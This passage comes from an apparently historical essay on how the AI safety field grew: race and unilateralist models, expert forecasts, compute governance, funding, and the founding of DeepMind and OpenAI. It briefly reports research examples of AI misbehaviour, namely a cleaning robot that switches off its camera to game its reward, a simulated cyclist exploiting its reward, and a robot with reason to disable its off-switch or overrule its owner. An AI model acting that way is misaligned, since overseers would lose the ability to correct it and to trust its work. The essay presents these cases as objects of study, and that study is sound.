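| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and adding teams rarely does. Surprisingly, teams' knowledge of their own or each other's capabilities also adds to the danger. A team that knows it is weak will try to compensate by skimping on safety. If every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster.

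Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can also reduce it. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model implies that governments should encourage teams to merge and should build trust between them, for example through joint projects. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested favouring lines of research in which recklessness gains little, although they thought the size of that gain would depend mostly on the technology itself. Their advice on secrecy was less clear. In the model, keeping capabilities private often lowers the risk, but they admitted that it can also destroy the trust needed for an agreement.

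In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, one participant objected that an AI may need some safety features just to work properly, in which case careful teams would be at less of a disadvantage. Another wanted to add a government regulator, which the model leaves out. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge worried that talk of an AI race could itself make rivals more hostile and help to start one. The model is still useful for showing how sensible teams can produce a result none of them wants, but its percentages are not estimates of any real danger.

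### The unilateralist's curse

Things can go wrong even if nobody is racing and everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studied situations in which any member of a group can act alone and the consequences affect everyone.

Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a discovery that would do more harm than good. Each lab judges honestly and independently, but has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. With 50 labs, it is about 92%. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where *p* is each actor's chance of making the mistake and *N* is the number of actors.

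The most optimistic actor makes the decision for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) opens by comparing this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

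The formula assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all ten labs relied on the same flawed study, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken publication would be closer to 5% than to 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become just enough less willing to act alone to cancel the bias. They could share their evidence, or each could consider what it would imply if they were the only one in favour. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but if there are four actors, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. The group could also vote, or let one member decide, chosen by a trait unrelated to optimism, such as height.

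The lesson for governments is that a group should make such decisions. American microbiologists did this without a law in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines the next year. But national rules may only move the problem to the level of countries, because the country that thinks best of a project is the one most likely to permit it. A treaty that every country has to ratify has the opposite weakness, since one mistakenly pessimistic country can block a good agreement.

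Bostrom and colleagues themselves raised a serious objection, the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Under a rule of deferring to his colleagues, he would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler as people who did good by defying those around them. It also notes that a 2013 draft of Bostrom and colleagues' paper conceded that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. Society already punishes dissent heavily, so a general rule in favour of conformity could hold back progress.

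One commenter replied that acting alone may have been good on balance until technology made some mistakes irreversible. Another post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw in all collective action, when fully rational actors would allow for it. The case for conformity is strongest for a narrow class of actions that could do enormous and irreversible harm. Disagreements about releasing a given AI model are usually about whether the release belongs in that class.

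### What to invent, and what to share

Bostrom had argued in 2002 that societies should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this policy differential technological development. Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away and the research needed to control it will take 25. If both went twice as fast, superintelligence would arrive in 10 years, still before the research was finished. If only the research sped up, and took 15 years, it would be finished five years before superintelligence arrived.

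Under this approach, a government would fund safety research more generously than AI in general, and perhaps delay some projects. The main difficulty is telling the two kinds of research apart. Bostrom himself later observed that basic AI research produces methods with a very wide range of uses, so officials can't easily hold back only the harmful ones. A delay in one country may also achieve little if another country carries on.

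*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard. The bare idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb is an idea hazard, because a capable team could work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when discussing facts that are already public shows an attacker where to look.

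MIRI later gave a similar reason for keeping its own results private, but the paper does not defend secrecy in general. Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, because ignorance can also be dangerous. If a response was necessary, a funder could pay for less of the risky research. Clumsy censorship can backfire, as the British government found in the 1980s when it tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller. Bostrom also repeated a warning from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz that people with access to secrets tend to defend secrecy because it gives them power.

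OpenAI, which promised openness when it launched in December 2015, made the question urgent for AI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected more openness to be good in the short term, since it would spread useful technology at little cost. He worried about the final stage before superintelligence, because the leader has only a small lead if every developer has the same algorithms. A careful team that needed six more months to install and test the controls on an otherwise complete AI could take that time if it were a year ahead, but not if its nearest rival were only a month behind. A close race could also rule out a safe design that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

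He thought that sharing safety methods and letting outsiders examine a project's goals would probably help, so he did not conclude that developers should keep everything secret. Openness about algorithms also made it less likely that a small group would take all the benefits of AI for itself, which was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for being open. A government following this analysis would encourage companies to share safety research but be wary of requiring them to publish their most capable systems.

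The argument divided people both inside and outside AI safety. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that many people justifiably feared letting a few developers create AGI and decide its values. Others reject Bostrom's priorities altogether. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers proprietary systems that control what everybody reads and watches far more dangerous than any imagined catastrophe from open ones. The disagreement is partly about which danger will arrive first, which the race model cannot determine.

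### When would it happen?

Governments rarely prepare for a danger that might be centuries away, so the Oxford researchers asked experts when it might arrive. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013, which received 170 replies from 549 invitations. Of the respondents, 72 came from two conferences on AGI in Oxford, 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in the field, and 26 belonged to the Greek AI association.

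The question was when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. On average, respondents put the chance that such machines would lead to an existential catastrophe at 18%. But the average was 24% among the AGI conference-goers and 8% among the most cited authors, so the overall figure depends heavily on who answered. Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with people interested in AI risk, later criticised the survey for relying too much on "weird futurist conferences".

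A larger survey in 2016 avoided this problem. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted everyone who published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 replied. They gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run result, such as human extinction, at 5%, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks.

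The answers were oddly sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outdo humans at every task, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The two questions are logically much the same, but respondents put a 50% chance on the first happening within 45 years and on the second within 122. Researchers who had studied in Asia also expected machines to outdo humans at every task sooner than those who had studied in North America did, in 30 years rather than 74.

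Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, thought Bostrom had made the danger sound too close. In 2016 he polled fellows of the main American AI society on when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who replied expected it within ten years, 67.5% said it would take more than 25, and 25% said it would never happen. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and one of Grace's co-authors, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell pointed out that he had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, an answer that is consistent with wanting to start work on the danger now.

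Ten years later, the most informative errors in the 2016 survey are those that underestimated the speed of progress. The researchers surveyed expected AI to write high-school essays better than people by 2026, and language models were writing competent ones by 2023. Their forecast of 2024 for translation was about right. They expected AI to outdo truck drivers by 2027, which looks doubtful because human drivers still do nearly all the work, although some driverless trucks carry freight on American highways.

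Their forecast for their own profession looks much worse. They expected that automating the job of an AI researcher would take between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. People still direct the work, so the job isn't fully automated, but it now seems very unlikely that this will take 80 years. The survey team asked again in 2023, and 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, about 14 years earlier than the 2016 group had estimated.

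The fellows in Etzioni's poll were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. The main 50% dates in all these surveys are still in the future, so it is too early to say which group judged best. For a government, the wide disagreement was probably more useful than any single date, because it was a reason to prepare early and keep measuring progress.

### From strategy to governance

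By 2018 Dafoe was leading a new Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) within the Future of Humanity Institute. He told 80,000 Hours, in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that almost a dozen people were working on the problem. According to GovAI's 2018 annual report, its funders included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, so some of its money came from the same small group as before. Its subject matter was now much closer to the everyday work of government.

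In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and several other institutions published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It described threats that did not depend on superintelligence. Within about five years, criminals, terrorists and oppressive states might, for example, use AI to send convincing fraudulent emails to thousands of people at once, turn commercial drones into weapons, or flood politics with fake videos.

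The report recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider misuse before they publish. It also suggested borrowing methods from computer security, such as having friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. These recommendations were mild, and mostly involved consultation and voluntary care. The idea that some AI research should stay unpublished was more contentious, because it conflicts with the scientific tradition of openness that LeCun defends. A list of promising attacks is also an attention hazard, as Bostrom defines the term.

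*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out a research agenda for the whole field, covering what is technically possible, how companies and states are likely to behave, and what ideal institutions would look like. Dafoe named four possible sources of catastrophe: permanent totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman AI with the wrong goals, and competition so intense that everyone gradually sacrifices what they value. MIRI had been preoccupied with the third, but a foreign ministry with no interest in superintelligence could still worry about the other three.

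To show why the work was urgent, Dafoe imagined a leading laboratory that realises it could reach superhuman abilities in important fields within 6 to 24 months if it made a big push. The laboratory and its government would need to know what to do, and nobody had prepared an answer. He described four kinds of international body that might prevent a race, each stronger than the one before:

1. An agency sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance.
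2. The agency also inspects projects and rules on violations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material, and states may then impose sanctions.
3. The agency has enough power to enforce the rules itself.
4. The agency controls the dangerous technology directly and has a monopoly on it.

Dafoe thought the standards agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The strongest version resembles the failed American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. He was unsure that great powers would ever give up so much, and he also saw that an authority strong enough to shut down any AI project might itself become tyrannical.

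He listed conditions that would make cooperation easier, and AI met few of them. States did not agree on what a treaty should contain, and inspectors would have trouble checking compliance. He was more hopeful about relations between China and the West, which he judged more cooperative than those between rivals in other arms races. That judgement is now outdated, and rivalry with China has since become a standard American argument against restraint.

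The agenda consists mainly of questions, including some about the institute's earlier work. For example, Dafoe asked whether races are most dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. He also warned readers not to expect strong advice on what to study first. That was reasonable for a new field, but the agenda gave officials no draft law to work from in 2018.

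### Computing power as a lever

One of Dafoe's questions was how to restrict access to AI research or to assets such as computing power ("compute"). Bostrom had already remarked in his paper on openness that governments could control computing power to some extent. Advanced chips are easier to control than algorithms, which can be emailed abroad. The chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and thousands of them in one building use a noticeable amount of electricity.

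Two other works from 2018 drew attention to hardware. Tim Hwang traced how chips and their supply chains shape the social effects of AI. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated that computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. If the most capable systems needed ever more chips, officials could find their developers by looking for the chips.

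Researchers later called this approach compute governance. Under it, a government would track advanced chips, require reports from anyone who trains a very large model, and restrict who may buy the hardware if necessary. Unlike the principle of conformity, it gives officials a quantity they can measure, and legislators eventually wrote compute thresholds into law.

Counting chips can miss dangerous models, because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could build an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the computation, well below the original threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch it would require a government to monitor many more developers. Bostrom had also allowed that the last step to superintelligence might be a single new algorithm rather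 than more hardware. In that case a small group with ordinary computers might get there first, and an inspector looking for large data centres would not find the group.

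## How far did they found the field of AI alignment?

MIRI's admirers and its harshest critics mostly agree that Yudkowsky and a few allies started the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to his work. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now attacks it, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that AI safety came directly out of a family of futurist ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Both sides have a reason to exaggerate, since admirers want to honour a founder and critics want to discredit the field by its origins.

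The evidence suggests that the early organisations only partly founded the field. They recruited many of its first researchers, persuaded its first big donors to fund it, and asked most of the questions about superintelligence. They supplied few of the technical methods, which came mainly from machine learning and engineering.

### Blogs, summits and workshops

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong later grew out of Yudkowsky's posts there. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings, including his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, helped them decide to join the field. Their memories are weak evidence of what they would otherwise have done, but in 2010 there were few other ways to come across the alignment problem.

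Yudkowsky, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the institute's annual Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, and it ran until 2012. It attracted well-known speakers such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers. The 2010 programme included an expert on talking parrots and a magician who exposed psychics, as well as Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year. The summits brought the institute publicity and contacts, but most of the speakers did not go on to work on AI risk.

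MIRI's workshops were smaller and produced more research. From late 2012, the institute invited mathematicians and computer scientists to spend about a week on its research problems. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, worked with Yudkowsky and others on how a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Nate Soares attended in 2013 while working as an engineer at Google, and was running MIRI by 2015.

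### Karnofsky's critique and change of mind

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which studies charities and recommends a few with strong evidence behind them. Donors kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute. GiveWell (2010) published his opinion that the institute was not a strong choice for a donor, though he planned to attend the next summit and was open to changing his mind. Karnofsky (2012) set out his reasons on LessWrong that May.

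Karnofsky supposed that the institute had designed a superintelligence with what it considered a Friendly goal, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof might contain an error, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine might have a false picture of the world. Cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of practice, and by the institute's own reasoning even a small one could be fatal. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail unless people can test them and correct what goes wrong.

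Karnofsky also accused the institute of neglecting a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and shows it to the user, who can ignore it. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the plan itself. Since nearly all software could run as a tool, he expected AGI could too, and that a tool AGI could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to beat their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to slow down and use a theory of friendliness.

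Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a system a tool does not much simplify the mathematics of making it safe. A systems administrator commented that they routinely wrote programs to answer questions and, once the programs were reliable, let them act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done the same, moving from chatbots that answer questions to agents that write and run code. Karnofsky's emphasis on trial and error has held up better, because most alignment researchers now experiment on real models.

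Karnofsky also thought the institute was badly run. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, largely agreed that it had been. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had asked for their advice before. Muehlhauser later moved to Open Philanthropy and came to lead its grant-making on AI governance.

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of a GiveWell project, and he had changed his mind about the danger from AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), he explained that he had originally assumed the experts had strong reasons not to worry and hadn't bothered to argue. As he got to know AI researchers, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and reports from a conference in Puerto Rico also influenced him. He gave effective altruists much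 of the credit for drawing attention to the problem.

He did not come to admire MIRI's research, and Open Philanthropy published its unfavourable review of MIRI's papers in the same month. MIRI had helped persuade the field's most important donor to support its cause without convincing him that its approach was right.

### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates expressed similar fears around the same time. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

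The book also became a standard text for recruits. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the Overthink podcast, Ahmed, a social scientist, described a small canon that newcomers read, which also included Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism.

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought researchers from universities and AI companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about superintelligence. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes the conference as a landmark event, and Soares later called it a turning point. The conference produced an open letter, signed by thousands of people, asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter did not mention extinction, so people who thought Bostrom's fears were absurd could still sign it.

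A paper attached to the letter divided the research into four areas. Verification means checking that engineers built a system correctly, and validity means checking that they built the right system. Security covers attacks by outsiders. Control covers whether people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong, the problem MIRI had studied in its work on a shutdown button.

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. This was a lot of money for such a small subject and gave academics a reason to take it up. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics still dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

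### From thought experiments to machine learning

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano was one of them. Another was Chris Olah, who had spoken at the last Singularity Summit. They argued that researchers could study accidents productively without discussing superintelligence, and they illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

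1. Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
2. Reward hacking: it earns points when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
3. Scalable oversight: it has to tell rubbish from lost property, but cannot ask its owner about every item.
4. Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
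5. Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits this paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) presents it as the point where Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical worries became a research programme, connecting, for example, negative side effects with the paperclip machine and scalable oversight with the supervision of a superintelligence.

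But machine-learning researchers had run into some of these problems on their own. In 1998, before MIRI existed, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because they had not penalised it for moving away. Yudkowsky's galaxy of tiny smiley faces is a much more extreme example of the same kind of mistake.

Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016. He had co-written the standard AI textbook, so academics could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. Open Philanthropy gave the centre a first grant of about $5.6 million and later more than $12 million. The centre's main approach was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do. Russell had proposed the method in 1998, before MIRI existed.

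The centre used related ideas to study the shutdown problem. Suppose a robot's plan has, by its own estimate, a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10 points. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, which is worth 6 points on average. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off-switch.

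This is close to the uncertainty about goals that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, but it adds a proof and a standard mathematical model. It has similar weaknesses. The robot loses its reason to defer once it is certain what the owner wants, and it may overrule an owner who often makes mistakes.

Christiano's later work drew on both traditions. He moved to OpenAI and in 2017 helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. This became a standard way to train chatbots. He had come to the problem through MIRI's circle, but the method built on earlier machine learning research, such as Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's 2008 work on training agents with human feedback.

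According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), AI safety still had no conference of its own by early 2021, although the main machine-learning conferences regularly held workshops on it.

### Money and people

MIRI stayed small while the field grew. It spent roughly $1 million to $2 million a year in the mid-2010s. MIRI (2025) put its annual spending from 2019 to 2024 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, peaking in 2020. It expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025 and about $8 million in 2026, by which time most of its work was communications and governance. Its first fundraiser in six years, at the end of 2025, aimed to raise $6 million including matching funds. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, enough to secure a matching grant of $1.6 million.

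Open Philanthropy had far more to spend. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post that compiles 323 events up to June 2026, gives its annual support for technical safety research:

| Year | Open Philanthropy's support |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 | $43.2 million |
| 2021 (the peak) | $81.7 million |

MIRI helped to create the field, but most of the field's money went to other organisations. Most of the increase in funding in 2017 came from Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was eight times as large as MIRI's grant that year. In 2019 Open Philanthropy also committed $55 million over five years to found CSET, the policy centre at Georgetown.

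The post also adds up individual grants from all sources. It counts about $128 million from 2014 to 2019, $242 million in 2022 and 2023, and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. MIRI's spending in 2025 was about a twentieth of the yearly average for 2024 to mid-2026. Governments supplied much of the recent money, including $159 million through Britain's AI safety institute. These totals are rough, because they include only the grants the post's author found, and the post dates MIRI's founding five years too late. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is still a dominant donor. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, reports that the donor has given more than $205 million to AI work since January 2024.

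Estimates of the field's size depend on who is counted as part of it. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, and about 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of whom did technical research. Roytburg and Miller used a much broader definition. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 authors whose papers matched safety keywords but no ethics keywords. Only 1,233 of them had written two or more such papers, so most were occasional contributors, and many probably never thought about superintelligence.

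*A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists only five events before 2013, all of them the founding of an organisation. Its later entries show how far the subject has moved from the founders' interests. Philosophy, strategy and agent foundations account for six of the nine events up to 2013 (67%), but 6% of the much larger number since 2024. Technical work on real models now makes up about 60%.

### The field's other ancestors

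Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should mean any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, the field includes work on biased algorithms and invasions of privacy, so MIRI did not found all of it. They acknowledge that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give the fullest version of this rival history. They searched two academic databases for AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers linked to 11 influential ones. From 2,783 candidates they kept 383, nearly all peer-reviewed. The largest of their eight categories dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred image that a classifier mislabels. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which included the work on corrigibility.

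They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering work, such as making aircraft and medicines safer. For example, research on controlling a robot within set limits comes from control theory, and research on reliable classifiers resembles reliability engineering. They also found that the number of publications had grown steadily since 2016, and attributed part of that growth to the spread of deep learning.

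Their method favours this conclusion, because a search for "robust" will find many papers by people who only wanted a more accurate classifier. The review also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical research. MIRI's followers published much of their work on these forums, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge are central to some parts of the field.

Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification, is another independent source of the field. Computer scientists had been developing it since the 1960s, and in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford extended it to small neural networks designed to stop drones from colliding. But engineers who specify the wrong goal can still prove that a machine will pursue it perfectly, and wrongly specified goals were Yudkowsky's concern from the start.

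Engineers would have studied robustness, reward hacking and verification without MIRI, and in several cases they already had. They would have been much less likely to spend the 2000s asking whether a machine might resist correction or fake good behaviour, because no system of the time could do either. The early organisations deserve most of the credit for making those questions a subject of research. MIRI did more to find recruits, while Bostrom's book and the Future of Life Institute's conference probably did more to persuade academics.

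### An epistemic community

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had merged into one epistemic community, a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography, meaning that they observed how the community worked. Ahmed told Overthink that they began with the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived fund that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried created in 2022, and looked at who was doing AI safety work. CITP, the Princeton centre where they worked, lists four sites of study:

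1. Career advice and web forums. A career service such as 80,000 Hours tells readers that the problem is important, solvable and neglected, and lists jobs in which they can work on it.
2. Forecasting. Members publish predictions about when powerful AI will arrive, which make the work seem more or less urgent.
3. Research. Members often post papers on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on them.
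4. Prize competitions. In 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its forecasts about AI.

Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities reinforced one another. A student might read *Superintelligence*, join a forum, take its career advice and end up at an AI company, still reading the same forum. Members also spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which kept their ideas in public debate. According to Ahmed, the community was not very large in 2022 but was very well funded.

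The money also reached people outside the community. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had accepted grants that freed them from teaching and had not looked into the ideas behind the money. She and her colleagues also saw forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism, which makes the community's influence harder to trace.

The study explains well how a small group grew and kept its shared beliefs. It is less useful for judging how much of the field that group founded, because a sample that starts from a fund linked to effective altruism will include many effective altruists. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review has the opposite bias. Roytburg and Miller's data do support the idea that researchers work in separate circles, since more than 80% of the collaborations they measured stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field that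 studies present harms such as discrimination.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after nearly 19 years. By the institute's account, it had faced growing administrative obstacles within the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The university said only that it regularly reviewed how best to organise its research.

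Some people connected the closure with a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and apologised for in January 2023. The email may have reduced support for the institute at the end, but it cannot explain the freeze, which started more than two years before the apology. A shortage of donors is also an unconvincing explanation, because funding for AI risk research was growing quickly while the institute was barred from raising money.

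The freeze had already pushed people to leave. GovAI became an independent nonprofit in 2021, and Dafoe moved to DeepMind. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 24 new AI safety organisations in 2024, more than in any other year it covers, so researchers who lost their place at Oxford had far more alternatives than Bostrom had when he founded the institute in 2005.

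## Did their warnings help to create the companies they worried about?

Dafoe's move from Oxford to DeepMind was not so odd, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who took the danger of superintelligence seriously before they tried to build it. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, describe a paradox in which the people who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to create it. Some critics go further and argue that the warnings sped up AI development.

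Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agrees. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter, meaning it as praise, that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky has blamed Elon Musk instead, writing that the launch of OpenAI "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by destroying an early spirit of cooperation. Neither man is neutral, because Altman benefits if a leading critic shares the responsibility and Yudkowsky has an obvious reason to place it elsewhere.

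Starting a company, speeding up the race and changing how companies behave are different kinds of influence, and the early organisations had more of some than others.

### DeepMind

Of DeepMind's three founders, Shane Legg had the closest ties to the Singularity Institute. His doctoral thesis proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence and won a research prize from the institute's Canadian branch, according to his TEDAI speaker biography. In 2011 he told LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

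In 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, were looking for money. According to *Book Review*, a Substack essay on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, hoping that a shared love of chess would get Thiel's attention. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million, becoming DeepMind's first major investors. Jaan Tallinn's investment fund joined later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

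The introduction mattered because few investors took AGI seriously in 2010. But Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, so he would probably have found another way to reach him.

The Summit gave DeepMind access to people who thought AGI was possible, whether or not it frightened them. Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, he liked the idea partly because it was unfashionable, and he stopped investing in late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and mainstream. He has since turned against Yudkowsky, whose institute he once funded. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer That He Funded* quotes him describing a modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

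Fear of AI had a clearer effect on the sale of DeepMind. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto built a neural network that was surprisingly good at recognising objects in photographs, and then auctioned themselves. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google beat Baidu and Microsoft with an offer of $44 million. Hassabis concluded that a small independent company could not compete for staff. He and his co-founders set two conditions for a buyer: no military use of their technology, and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind for $650 million.

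### OpenAI

Musk was worried about AI before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Around 2012 he told Hassabis over lunch that he planned to colonise Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there, and Musk soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. Neuron Makers, an online history, suggests that Bostrom's book gave an existing unease "a structure, a vocabulary, the appearance of rigor".

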